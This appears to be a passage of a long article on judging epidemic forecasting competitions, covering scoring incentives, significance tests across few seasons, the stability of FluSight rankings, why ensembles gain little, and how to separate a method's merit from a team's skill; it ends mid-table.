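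The best contestants all make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. The forecasts of less accurate contestants scatter around the true probabilities, and a few of these contestants happen to err in the direction of what occurred. Aldous gives an example with 100 events, each with a true probability of 50%, where the score is the total squared error. A perfect forecaster scores 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With enough such contestants, somebody will probably score about 23.

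Disease competitions probably avoid the extreme version of this paradox, which disappears in Aldous's simulations when even the best contestants are some way from the true probabilities. Early in a dengue season, every team is in that position. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, whereas people who study the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. The dengue competition had 16 teams rather than 300, which leaves less room for a lucky outsider, but it also had far fewer than 100 independent questions. Even in Aldous's more realistic simulations, the winner was less likely to be among the best few forecasters than intuition suggests.

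Some forecasters do win repeatedly. Aldous quotes research on a geopolitical tournament whose organisers moved the top performers into elite teams each year. These forecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. A disease competition would need decades to include that many independent questions about epidemic peaks.

### Why a prize for first place encourages gambling

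Even under a proper score, a team can sometimes improve its chance of finishing first by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Team A thinks an event is 80% likely and expects Team B to report 90%. If Team A reports 80%, it wins only if the event does not happen, so by its own estimate it has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% raises that chance to 80%, because Team A then wins if the event happens.

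Some competitors choose their forecasts to win or keep a high rank. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science site Kaggle to forecast a US college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled both the games and what the other entrants would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. MacKay saw similar behaviour at York. Players who were behind made bolder forecasts near the end, while MacKay made cautious ones to protect a lead. After the department switched to the logarithmic score, some players put all their probability on one outcome in their last forecasts and finished with a score of minus infinity.

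MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance, so that nobody knows the standings. The 80% and 90% example still applies, because Team A needs only a guess about its rival. A competition with regular revisions can't use this remedy. Its organiser can hold back the standings until the season ends, but in a live competition with public forecasts, any team can calculate them.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner without an element of chance can always give every forecaster a strict reason to be honest. They therefore propose a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With two teams, each starts at 50%, and the organiser adds half the difference between their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the score is one minus the squared error:

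| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Team A's overall chance, by its own 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A reports 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| Team A reports 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Team B reports 90% in both rows. Honest reporting now improves a team's chance of winning, but only slightly, and the more accurate team's chance is barely above one half. A second version runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to the team that wins the most lotteries. With enough events, it almost always picks the most accurate team. But it is guaranteed to reward honest reporting only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's view of the others. Epidemic peaks in neighbouring places don't meet that condition, and a disease competition has few events.

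A simpler way to discourage gambling is to remove the prize. CDC no longer offers the prize money that came with its first influenza challenge, according to The Scientist's *How Bad Will the Flu Season Get?*. Teams can still win the honour of coming first, so the incentive is weaker but not gone. The dengue results show no sign of deliberate gambling, although it would look the same as the overconfidence that many teams showed. Gambling may also do less harm to an ensemble than to a ranking. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions about what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones.

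### Tests for a difference, and what they assume

Any comparison of two methods should start from paired differences, the gaps between their scores on the same forecasts. Pairing removes the difficulty the methods share. In the invented four-season example, season 3 was hard for both, so treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.31 for the gap instead of 0.13.

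The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average paired difference in score by its standard error, allowing for correlation between forecasts made close together in time. It assumes a long series in which the gap between the methods behaves in much the same way throughout. Taggart and colleagues used a version of it to compare their five simulated forecasters, and it suited that experiment, which had 10,000 independent cases.

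One influenza season provides about 30 weekly score differences between two methods. They are small in quiet weeks and large around the peak, which violates the test's assumption. Even a significant result would show only that method A did better over those 30 weeks than week-to-week noise would explain. The test doesn't measure how much the gap changes from one winter to the next, so it can't show that A will do better next year.

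Resampling whole seasons deals with that problem in principle. The organiser draws seasons at random with replacement, keeping each season's forecasts together, recalculates the average gap and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. But with four seasons there are only 35 different combinations to draw. In the invented example, method A won every season, so it also wins in every resample. The interval runs from 0.20 to 0.60, which seems to prove that A is better, but the t-test's interval is about twice as wide and includes zero. Resampling individual forecasts would be worse, because it treats the 13 forecasts of one peak as 13 independent observations.

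The Friedman test compares many models at once by ranking them on each task, averaging each model's ranks and checking whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a comparison of methods on many epidemic datasets, used this test because it does not require normally distributed data or equal variances. A follow-up calculation gives the critical distance, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant. The gaps among the pre-trained forecasting models were smaller than this at every forecast horizon, so the results do not show which of them was best. Most of the other methods were significantly worse than the top-ranked model.

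For 16 teams, the usual formula for the critical distance gives these figures:

| Independent seasons or tasks | Gap in average rank needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.5 places |
| 8 | 8.2 places |
| 52 | 3.2 places |

With 16 teams, the largest possible gap in rank is 15 places. Over four seasons, the test could distinguish a team that nearly always wins from one that nearly always finishes last, but few other pairs.

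A confidence set of models is a more direct answer to the organiser's question. The procedure starts with every model and tests whether all of them could be equally good. If not, it removes the worst and repeats the test until it no longer finds a difference among those left. The final set should contain the best model with a stated probability, such as 95%. After four seasons it should usually contain most of the models. But the common version estimates chance variation by resampling the scores, so with very few seasons it can remove good models too easily.

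An organiser can also put an interval on each team's place. If two of 16 teams are significantly better than a given team and five are significantly worse, its interval runs from third to eleventh. Sixteen teams make 120 pairs, so testing each pair at a 5% threshold would produce about six false differences if all the teams were equally good. The organiser therefore needs a stricter threshold for each pair.

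With few seasons, the sign test and the t-test on seasonal averages are the most trustworthy of these tools. They rarely detect a difference, but they don't overstate the evidence much. The t-test assumes that the seasonal gaps are normally distributed, and four values are too few to check this.

### Do many places make up for few seasons?

Organisers can reply that their competitions cover many places. FluSight's admissions forecasts cover 52 states and territories, so one winter supplies 52 peaks instead of one. This helps a great deal if a model's advantage in Ohio is unrelated to its advantage in Oregon. The formula for correlated scores shows how quickly the benefit fades when it isn't:

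| Correlation between places | Independent places that 52 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 |
| 0.05 | 14.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

The correlation is certainly above zero. In 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained 81% of outcomes across all places, weeks and forecast distances. If places had missed independently at that rate, the intervals would have covered about 42 of the 52 places in a typical week, and rarely fewer than 36 or more than 48. In the November week when admissions rose quickly, the one-week-ahead intervals covered only about 15. These shared misses don't directly show that one model's advantage over another is shared across states, but a model that handles a national surge well will probably gain in most of them.

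Suppose the gap between two models' scores varies from season to season with a standard deviation of 0.2, shared by all places, and from place to place within a season with a standard deviation of 0.6. The gaps in any two places in the same season then have a correlation of 0.1. An estimate of the long-run gap from one season in 52 places has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.6²/52) = 0.22. Covering ten times as many places would reduce it only to 0.20. Two seasons in just ten places would give a slightly smaller standard error, √(0.2²/2 + 0.6²/20) = 0.195.

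An organiser who can add places should therefore choose ones with different climates and epidemic histories. Ten cities far apart provide more evidence than ten neighbouring ones. Results from many places in one season can still show reliably which model did best that season, and whether its advantage was widespread or came from a few states.

### How stable FluSight's rankings have been

Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023), in *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons*, directly tested the stability of rankings. They compared the 11 entries submitted regularly in both of the first two seasons of hospital admission forecasts, 2021–22 and 2022–23. They calculated each forecast's weighted interval score relative to FluSight's baseline and ranked the entries by their median relative score. They worked for a company that had entered its own forecasts,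 and they identified the entries by number instead of name.

Several entries, including the FluSight ensemble, ranked high in both seasons, but others changed rank considerably. Forecaster-07 improved greatly in the second season, while Forecaster-01 fell. Nagraj and colleagues conclude that it is not safe to assume a method that worked in one season will work in the next.

Performance also varied between states. In 2021–22, nearly every entry beat the baseline in Alabama and Wyoming, but only one or two did in Arizona and Hawaii. Forecaster-07 had the best median score in Kansas and Forecaster-12 the best in North Dakota, though neither did as well elsewhere. Nagraj and colleagues suggest that some methods suit particular places and that teams could submit forecasts mainly where they do best. The evidence for this is thin, because with 21 entries and 50 states, luck alone would make an average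 entry the best in two or three states. A team should check that its advantage in a state lasts for a second season before it drops the others.

The two seasons were very different. Admissions peaked unusually late in 2021–22, and the usable data began only in January 2022. Nagraj and colleagues found no major changes in the teams' descriptions of their methods, but they think teams probably made improvements between the seasons. Some of the changes in rank may therefore reflect better models instead of luck.

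CDC's own results let readers look at the whole order. Ten entries, not counting CDC's ensemble and baseline, met its rules in both seasons. The table gives the relative scores from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, where lower is better, with each entry's place among the ten:

| Entry | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 (1st) | 0.67 (2nd) |
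| PSI-DICE | 0.83 (2nd) | 0.70 (3rd) |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 (3rd) | 0.80 (4th) |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 (4th) | 0.82 (6th) |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 (5th) | 0.61 (1st) |
| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 (joint 6th) | 0.81 (5th) |
| SigSci-TSENS | 1.03 (joint 6th) | 1.00 (8th) |
| CU-ensemble | 1.08 (8th) | 0.83 (7th) |
| UVAFluX-Ensemble | 1.27 (9th) | 1.11 (9th) |
| SigSci-CREG | 1.97 (10th) | 1.33 (10th) |

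The correlation between the two sets of places is high, at about 0.8. Apart from MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which went from slightly worse than the baseline to first, no entry moved more than two places. This is more encouraging than what Nagraj and colleagues found, partly because a median, unlike an average, ignores a model's worst misses. The comparison covers only teams that came back, and two seasons can't show that the order will last. But it suggests that one season's ranking can separate strong entries from weak ones fairly well, even when it can't identify the best.

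First place has been much less stable. CMU-TimeSeries led in 2021–22, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH in 2022–23, a University of Massachusetts model called Flusion in 2023–24 and Google's entry in 2025–26. Flusion did not appear in CDC's results for the season before it won. According to *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, three of the top five in 2022–23 were also in the top five a year later, but MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH dropped from first to fifth and CDC's ensemble rose from fifth to second. Google's win among 39 models is also a one-season result. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* that model performance varied by season.

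In the missing season, 2024–25, a model's rank depended on the measure. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its model, InfluPaint, came first of 36 on the average weighted interval score, at 97.9, but 11th on the relative score. Its 50% intervals contained only 14.8% of outcomes, so its forecasts were extremely overconfident. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, which apparently covers the same season, ranks a different model, PSI-PROF, first on the average score, at 128.6. The averages are so far apart that the two analyses must have included different forecasts.

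An earlier version of *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that InfluPaint ranked ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and later ranked near the bottom. The team revised the method between seasons, so the rankings alone can't show how much of InfluPaint's rise to first came from the revision and how much from luck.

Ranks vary even more from one forecast to the next. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* ranked models separately for each place, week and forecast distance, up to 17,006 times per model, and every model came first for some of these forecasts. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise almost any model as the most accurate by choosing a state and month in which it did well.

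Stability also matters when organisers give more weight in an ensemble to models that have done well. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) notes that this weighting worked well for COVID-19 deaths, where the models' skill was good and steady, but less well for cases, where their skill changed from week to week.

### Reporting a ranking

A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. In 2023–24, according to *Flusion* (2024), Flusion had a relative score of 0.610 (lower is better), while FluSight's ensemble and one anonymous model both had 0.731. The ensemble would rank second and the anonymous model third because their average weighted interval scores were 35.5 and 35.6, although the anonymous model's median forecasts had a smaller average error. Further down, four models had relative scores between 0.851 and 0.865. Flusion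 had a large lead in this one season, but most of the places below it depended on tiny differences.

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* gives each model's relative score, both overall and by state, the coverage of its intervals and the share of forecasts it submitted. An organiser can make such a report more informative by adding intervals for the scores, tiers and results by season. The next table includes these for methods A and B from the invented example and a third method, C. The figures are each method's improvement in logarithmic score over the baseline.

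| Method | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Season 4 | Average | 95% interval | Tier | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.13 to 1.07 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.02 to 0.42 | 1 | 1–2 |
| C | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.95 | −1.25 to −0.65 | 2 | 3 |

The first tier contains the leader and every method that a paired test can't distinguish from it. The organiser should announce the test and its threshold before the season, since the size of the first tier depends on both. The intervals alone don't determine the tiers. Method A can be significantly better than the baseline when method B isn't, even though a direct test finds no significant difference between A and B. Readers often take the difference in significance as proof that A beats B.

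Separate columns for each season show whether an average depends heavily on one exceptional year. Coelho similarly charted the rank of the best overall model in Brazil's dengue competition for each test season. The Brazilian organisers also divided each model's score by the number of cases in the test period, so that a large epidemic would not decide the result by itself.

Each row in a ranking should describe a single method. FluSight asks teams to enter a substantially changed model under a new name, so a new method doesn't get credit for an old one's scores. Organisers who pool several seasons need this rule. They should also mark entries whose teams report smaller changes, because four seasons of a method that changed every summer are closer to four one-season results than to one four-season result.

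## Which findings recur, and what they say about methods

A few seasons are rarely enough to tell which team is best, but they can be enough to learn something about forecasting in general. A pattern that appears for influenza in the US, dengue in Brazil and COVID-19 in Europe is unlikely to be due to chance in a single season. The most consistent pattern is that ensembles do well.

### Ensembles rank high, though not always first

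Hines and colleagues compared ten FluSight seasons, six with outpatient visits as the target and four with hospital admissions, and found that CDC's ensemble was among the best forecasts every season. The next table gives the ensemble's record for hospital admissions, from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* and CDC's reports on later seasons.

| Season | Ensemble's place | Entries ahead of it | Places where it at least matched the baseline |
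|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 2nd | 1 | 47 of 52 |
| 2022–23 | 5th | 4 | 52 of 52 |
| 2023–24 | 2nd | 1 | All |
| 2025–26 | 7th | 6 | All |

As the last column shows, the ensemble's main strength is that it rarely does badly anywhere. In 2022–23 its score relative to the baseline (lower is better) ranged from 0.63 in its best state or territory to 1.00 in its worst. The single models' relative scores ranged from 0.32 to 12.35, so in at least one place a model scored about twelve times worse than the baseline, which repeats the latest count.

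In the first two of these seasons, the ensemble matched the baseline in more places than any single entry did. In 2025–26, CDC counted 12 models, including the ensemble, that beat the baseline everywhere. The strongest entries may have become more dependable, or the baseline may have been unusually poor that winter.

An official who uses the ensemble doesn't have to guess which model will keep performing well. Following the previous season's winner would have worked in 2022–23, when CMU-TimeSeries beat the ensemble again, but not in 2023–24, when MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH finished behind the ensemble.

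Weighting the models can help. For the 2017–18 season, Reich and colleagues weighted their 21 component models to make the combination as accurate as possible in past seasons, a technique called stacking. Their ensemble beat all 21 components and CDC's plain average of every submitted model, and came second in a challenge with 22 teams.

#### Europe

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast in 2023 to forecast influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections one to four weeks ahead in 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers its first two winters. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds, but its prediction intervals tended to be too narrow.

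The European COVID-19 hub had a similar result. It collected forecasts for 32 countries from 48 models between March 2021 and March 2022, and the organisers evaluated 29 of those models. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* describes the ensemble's performance as consistently strong. In Influcast, Italy's influenza project, the ensemble ranked first once, second twice and third once in four comparisons reported in *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025).

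Germany's 2024–25 project is the clearest exception to the usual advantage of ensembles. Eight models forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models. Bracher and colleagues reported that the ensembles in the German-Polish COVID-19 study of 2020 also did well but did not clearly dominate.

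#### Dengue in many countries

Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts*, tested ensembles in more than 180 places, most of them provinces of Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The ensembles consistently ranked among the top three models, though not always first. The gains in accuracy were small. For forecasts one month ahead, the best ensemble's average error was 38.5% of the reported count, compared with 40% for the best single model. In Malaysia the plain average of the models ranked sixth.

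The researchers also made real-time forecasts in 2022 and 2023, using the models' recent records in two ways. One method averaged the models, giving more weight to those with smaller recent errors, and finished in the top three 3,318 times. The other used only the model that had done best over the previous three months, and finished in the top three 2,310 times. Always using one particular component model did better than that, with 2,989 top-three finishes.

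#### Brazil's competitions

In June 2024 Infodengue, a Brazilian early-warning system for dengue, opened a competition with ten test targets (two years in each of five states), according to Fiocruz, the public health institute that helps run it. Six teams took part. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* reports that no model was consistently best, especially in 2024, when Brazil had a record epidemic in unusual weather. The organisers therefore presented ensembles as their main result.

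The 2025 competition was larger, with 15 teams submitting 19 models, of which 15 reached the final analysis. Teams had weekly counts for every state from 2010 onward and forecast four seasons, as Coelho describes. Three were test seasons, from 2022–23 to 2024–25, and the fourth, 2025–26, had not yet begun. Each season started in week 41, but teams could use data only up to week 25, so they had to forecast from 16 weeks to more than a year ahead, much further than in FluSight.

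The model with the best record overall changed rank from one test season to the next. The organisers then chose the five models that did best in the first two test seasons, took the median of their forecasts and tested this ensemble on the third season. Coelho reports that the ensemble was 12% more accurate on average than the best single model, and more consistent across states.

Choosing the five models on earlier seasons was a sound design, because the third season could not influence the choice. But the evidence comes from one season, and the teams' forecasts for 2025–26 could use data up to June 2025, when most of the 2024–25 season was over. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center reports in *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* that the organisers planned another competition for 2026 and that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*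 has published the 2024 results.

### Why averaging gains so little

In the US COVID-19 hub, the ensemble, an average of many models, was barely more accurate than the best single model. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) points out that between April 2020 and November 2021 the ensemble's error was 0.66 times the baseline's, compared with 0.67 for the best model and 0.87 for the typical model. The ensemble should have beaten the best model easily if the models' errors had cancelled out.

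The errors of the hub's models for COVID-19 cases had an average correlation of about 0.60 between any two models. Sorting the models into four groups raised the correlation within groups to 0.91, so the dozens of entries were in effect a few families of similar models. Teams use much the same data and tune their models for individual accuracy, which makes the models more alike.

Their calculation of the lost benefit contains a mistake. For an ideal ensemble of 28 weak models with independent errors, each 0.95 times the baseline's, they divide 0.95 by 28 to get an error of 0.03. Averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28 but their typical size only by √28, so the correct figure is about 0.18. This is still far better than 0.66, so their argument holds.

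The formula for correlated scores applies to models' errors too. Averaging N unbiased, equally accurate models multiplies their typical error by √((1 + (N − 1)r)/N), where r is the correlation between any two models' errors. For 28 models that each have an error of 0.87, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
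| 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 |

The figure for a correlation of 0.6 is close to the 0.66 the ensemble achieved. The match is only suggestive, because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the accuracy figures from death forecasts. But it shows why recruiting more teams of the same kind does little. Doubling the number of models from 28 to 56 would reduce the error only from 0.682 to 0.678.

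### Forecasts miss the turns

Forecasts of all kinds do worst when an epidemic changes direction or speed. FluSight's 2022–23 ensemble missed the November surge even one week ahead, and its four-week-ahead forecasts were worse. In the worst week, the 95% intervals of those four-week forecasts contained the outcome for only about eight of the 52 states and territories (15%). In 2023–24, the ensemble's national 50% intervals missed the rise in November and the fall in January, and CDC recorded the season's lowest coverage in the last week of December, when admissions peaked. The ensemble missed the rise and the fall again in 2025–26.

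The German project had the same difficulty. Many of its models predicted a curve that was too flat and turned down too early, with severe infections peaking in late January when the actual peak came in mid-February. RespiCast's ensemble also lost part of its advantage in some weeks. The organisers suspect causes such as changes in the epidemic, noisy or late data and fewer participating teams.

Peaks are hard to forecast, probably mainly because counts just before a peak look like counts in an epidemic that will keep growing. A team that misjudges the peak by two weeks will be wrong at several forecast distances. Skill also falls quickly with distance. In the seven-season comparison by Reich and colleagues, the best short-term model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.55 one week ahead and 0.31 four weeks ahead. Of the 22 models, 15 beat a forecast based on past seasons in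 at least six of the seven seasons when forecasting one week ahead, but only seven did so four weeks ahead.

Ensembles can add a problem of their own by flattening the peak. Suppose three models all forecast a peak of 300 admissions but disagree about the week:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
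| Model C | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Median | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The ensemble's weekly median never rises above 200, although every model forecasts a peak of 300. A hospital that read the peak from that curve would prepare for a third fewer patients than any model forecast. The organiser can avoid this by collecting forecasts of the peak height as a separate target and combining those. This effect can't explain all the missed peaks, because many of Germany's individual models were also too flat.

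### No type of model leads everywhere

Hines and colleagues found that no type of model consistently did best across FluSight's ten seasons. Statistical models generally beat mechanistic and machine learning models while the target was outpatient visits, but there was no consistent difference after the target changed to hospital admissions. Statistical models may have benefited from outpatient data going back to 1997, whereas the admissions data were new, but this is only a guess because the teams changed too.

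Comparing the best models can also give a different answer from comparing typical ones. Reich and colleagues studied the seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17, which overlap with the earlier part of that record. The best model they found for short-term targets came from Columbia University and the best for seasonal targets from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and both simulate transmission.

The leading model also varied by location. For the US as a whole, Columbia's best model assigned an average probability of 0.47 to the correct short-term answers, while a seasonal time-series model from the University of Massachusetts assigned 0.53. In Region 6, which includes Texas, Columbia's model scored 0.32 and the time-series model 0.19.

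Even within one season, the way an organiser summarises the scores can reverse the order. In 2022–23, CDC's evaluation included three models labelled only as mechanistic and six labelled only as statistical. Their scores relative to the baseline, where lower is better, were:

| Summary | Three mechanistic models | Six statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.89 |
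| Mean, scored on the logarithmic scale | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Statistical models look better in the first row and mechanistic models in the other two. The reversal is due to one mechanistic model, CovidSP, which scored 1.88 on the ordinary scale and 0.82 on the logarithmic scale. Because the ranking depends on one team's bad weeks, it doesn't support a claim about a whole class of models.

### Why a ranking can't credit a method

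A ranking reflects a team's choice of method together with everything else about the team, such as its experience, data, computing power and the hours it spent looking for faults.

#### Few teams stand for each type

A competition may have hundreds of thousands of forecasts and still include only a few independent examples of a method. Reich and colleagues marked seven of their 22 models as mechanistic, but six of those were versions of one Columbia system, and those six were also the only models that used data from outside the outpatient surveillance system. Comparing the mechanistic and statistical models in that group therefore largely means comparing Columbia's models with everyone else's, and models that used the extra data with models that didn't.

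The same problem affects other competitions. In FluSight's 2021–22 evaluation, four of the 11 purely statistical entries were related versions of a model from one laboratory, and all four did worse than the baseline. In Brazil's 2025 competition, two of the three mechanistic models came from the same team.

The labels are also rough. For 2023–24, CDC assigned them by searching the teams' descriptions for keywords, then asked the teams to check the result. The keyword "dynamics" marked a model as mechanistic, and "Bayesian" marked it as having an artificial intelligence or machine learning component. But Bayesian methods are a general way of estimating unknown quantities, and a modeller can use them to fit a straight line or a simulation of transmission. A model could have several labels, and one that matched no keywords for either of these categories was labelled statistical by default.

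CDC reasonably used these labels only for information. Any correlation between them and scores would partly reflect how teams describe their work. In 2022–23, before CDC introduced this keyword scheme, its evaluation listed InfluPaint as statistical, although the model generates epidemic curves the way image generators produce pictures.

#### Tuning can matter more than the idea

A model's ranking can depend heavily on how far it has been developed. InfluPaint ranked 24th of 27 on average score in 2023–24 and first the following season. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* attributes the improvement to better training data and a better way of fitting the generated curves to the weeks already observed. The first version had often produced curves that did not join up with the latest counts. Luck probably helped too, but the 2023–24 results alone would have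 been a poor reason to dismiss this kind of model.

In a more direct comparison, Wu and colleagues ran the component models in their dengue research both with ordinary settings and after careful tuning. With ordinary settings, nearly all of them did worse than a forecast that repeats the latest count. The settings could change a model considerably. The simplest version of the autoregressive model predicted cases from the previous four months, while the tuned version could use the previous 24 months, worked with the logarithms of the counts and limited the weight of all but the two most recent months. A competition would label both versions autoregressive.

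#### The effect of experience

Teams that have taken part before tend to do better. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* found higher skill among teams that had entered earlier challenges. Hines and colleagues found that accuracy was positively correlated with the number of years a team had taken part, and the correlation was statistically significant in four seasons.

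Some teams certainly learn from competing, but the same correlation would appear if nobody learned anything and the weaker teams left. Suppose four new teams have relative scores of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 (lower is better), and the two worst drop out. The next year, four more teams join with the same four scores. The returning teams average 0.8 and the newcomers 1.0, although no team has improved.

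In FluSight, ten entries qualified for evaluation in both 2021–22 and 2022–23. Selection, rather than experience, probably explains much of their lead in the second season, when their median relative score was 0.82, against 0.96 for the six other entries. They were already ahead in 2021–22, before a season of admissions forecasts could have given them an advantage, with a median of 1.03 against 1.39 for the 11 entries that did not qualify again.

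A method can look good because experienced teams use it. If the teams that have competed longest happen to prefer statistical models, those models will rank well even if they would give a newcomer no advantage over other methods.

#### The dengue regression again

The 2015 dengue competition is a useful test of these arguments because its organisers tried to estimate the effect of each method. Their regression adjusted for season, city and forecast date, but it could not adjust for team skill because each team used essentially one approach.

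The effect of climate data in that regression is therefore a comparison between two groups of teams. Suppose that half of the 16 teams have some feature, and that teams' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 for unrelated reasons. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of 0.8 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.4. Set against that, the organisers' estimates look like this, with positive numbers meaning better scores:

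| Feature | Estimated effect on the score | Effect divided by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Several models combined | +1.02 | 2.6 |
| Mechanistic model | −0.65 | −1.6 |
| Climate data | −0.14 | −0.4 |

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, but with any plausible value, the effect of climate data is well within the range expected by chance. The standard error would be larger if fewer than half the teams had the feature.

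There are also other reasons why these results do not rule out a benefit from climate data. Weather affects mosquitoes weeks before it affects case counts, so climate data may matter most for long-range forecasts and add little once the counts have started to rise. Teams also had only nine training seasons for Iquitos, which makes it easy to fit weather patterns that were coincidences. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center says that its model, which uses temperature, rainfall and drought, was among the best in Brazil during the 2024 epidemic. This does not prove that climate data help, since the same team might have done well without them.

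The finding that combined models forecast more accurately is more credible because organisers' ensembles provide a better comparison. Teams that build several models may do well because they have more staff, but an organiser's ensemble uses the same forecasts that the individual teams submitted. When it beats nearly all of them, team quality can't be the explanation.

### Designs that separate the method from the team

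#### One team changes one component

The clearest evidence comes when a team changes one part of its model and leaves the rest unchanged. Columbia's six entries in the seven-season comparison came close to this. Each simulated an influenza epidemic and used a procedure called a filter to adjust the simulation every week as new counts arrived. The team combined three filters with two versions of the simulation.

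In the simpler version, SIRS, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and eventually become susceptible again. The other, SEIRS, adds a stage for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. The table shows the average probability each combination assigned to the correct answers for the whole US; higher is better.

| Filter | Seasonal targets, SEIRS | Seasonal targets, SIRS | Short-term targets, SEIRS | Short-term targets, SIRS |
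|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adjustment Kalman filter | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Rank histogram filter | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The simpler simulation was better with every filter. It did better on seasonal targets in 32 of 33 comparisons across the US and its ten regions, and tied in the other. The same team built both versions, so differences in experience, data or effort can't explain the gap.

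The 33 comparisons cover only seven seasons and only Columbia's system, so the extra stage might help another team's simulation. The pattern was also less regular for short-term targets. In Region 1, the New England states, SEIRS did better with all three filters.

An organiser could collect this kind of evidence deliberately by inviting each team to submit a second version of its model with one component removed, such as the climate data. The organiser would leave these versions out of the ranking, so a weaker one would not lower a team's position. If ten teams removed the same component, the organiser could compare forecasts with and without it in ten different systems.

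#### Adjusting for difficulty

Where teams won't submit variants, the organiser can at least compare them fairly. Teams join at different times and forecast different places, so one type of model can look worse only because its targets were harder to forecast. Suppose every model scores 0.2 in quiet weeks and 0.6 in a surge, where lower is better. Statistical models that made 80% of their forecasts in quiet weeks would average 0.28, while mechanistic models that made only 20% of theirs in quiet weeks would average 0.52, although the two types are equally good.

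*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* applies an adjustment of this kind to 181,851 forecasts from 47 models in the European COVID-19 hub, made between March 2021 and March 2023. The researchers sorted the models into types such as mechanistic, statistical and agent-based, which simulate individual people. Their regression adjusted for differences between countries over time, the state of the epidemic, how far ahead each forecast was made, and the individual models. Adjusting for individual models keeps a model with thousands of forecasts from counting as thousands of independent examples of its type.

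The types appeared to differ in accuracy before the adjustment, but there was little systematic difference afterwards. Models that forecast a single country did slightly better than models covering several, but the evidence for this was weak.

This shows that a large part of an apparent difference between methods can come from when and where people used them. It doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The researchers acknowledge that they had few independent models and probably did not account for everything that makes a forecast difficult. Much of the variation between models remained unexplained, and the regression did not measure a team's skill.

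#### Measuring what a model adds

If the organiser wants a good ensemble, the most accurate model may not be the most useful one. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024), by Minsu Kim, Evan Ray and Nicholas Reich, proposes scoring each model by its contribution to the ensemble's accuracy. The score depends on the model's accuracy and on how its errors relate to the other models' errors.

The simplest version compares the ensemble with and without the model. Suppose three models forecast hospital admissions in two weeks, and the ensemble is their average:

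| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Average error alone | Ensemble's error without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
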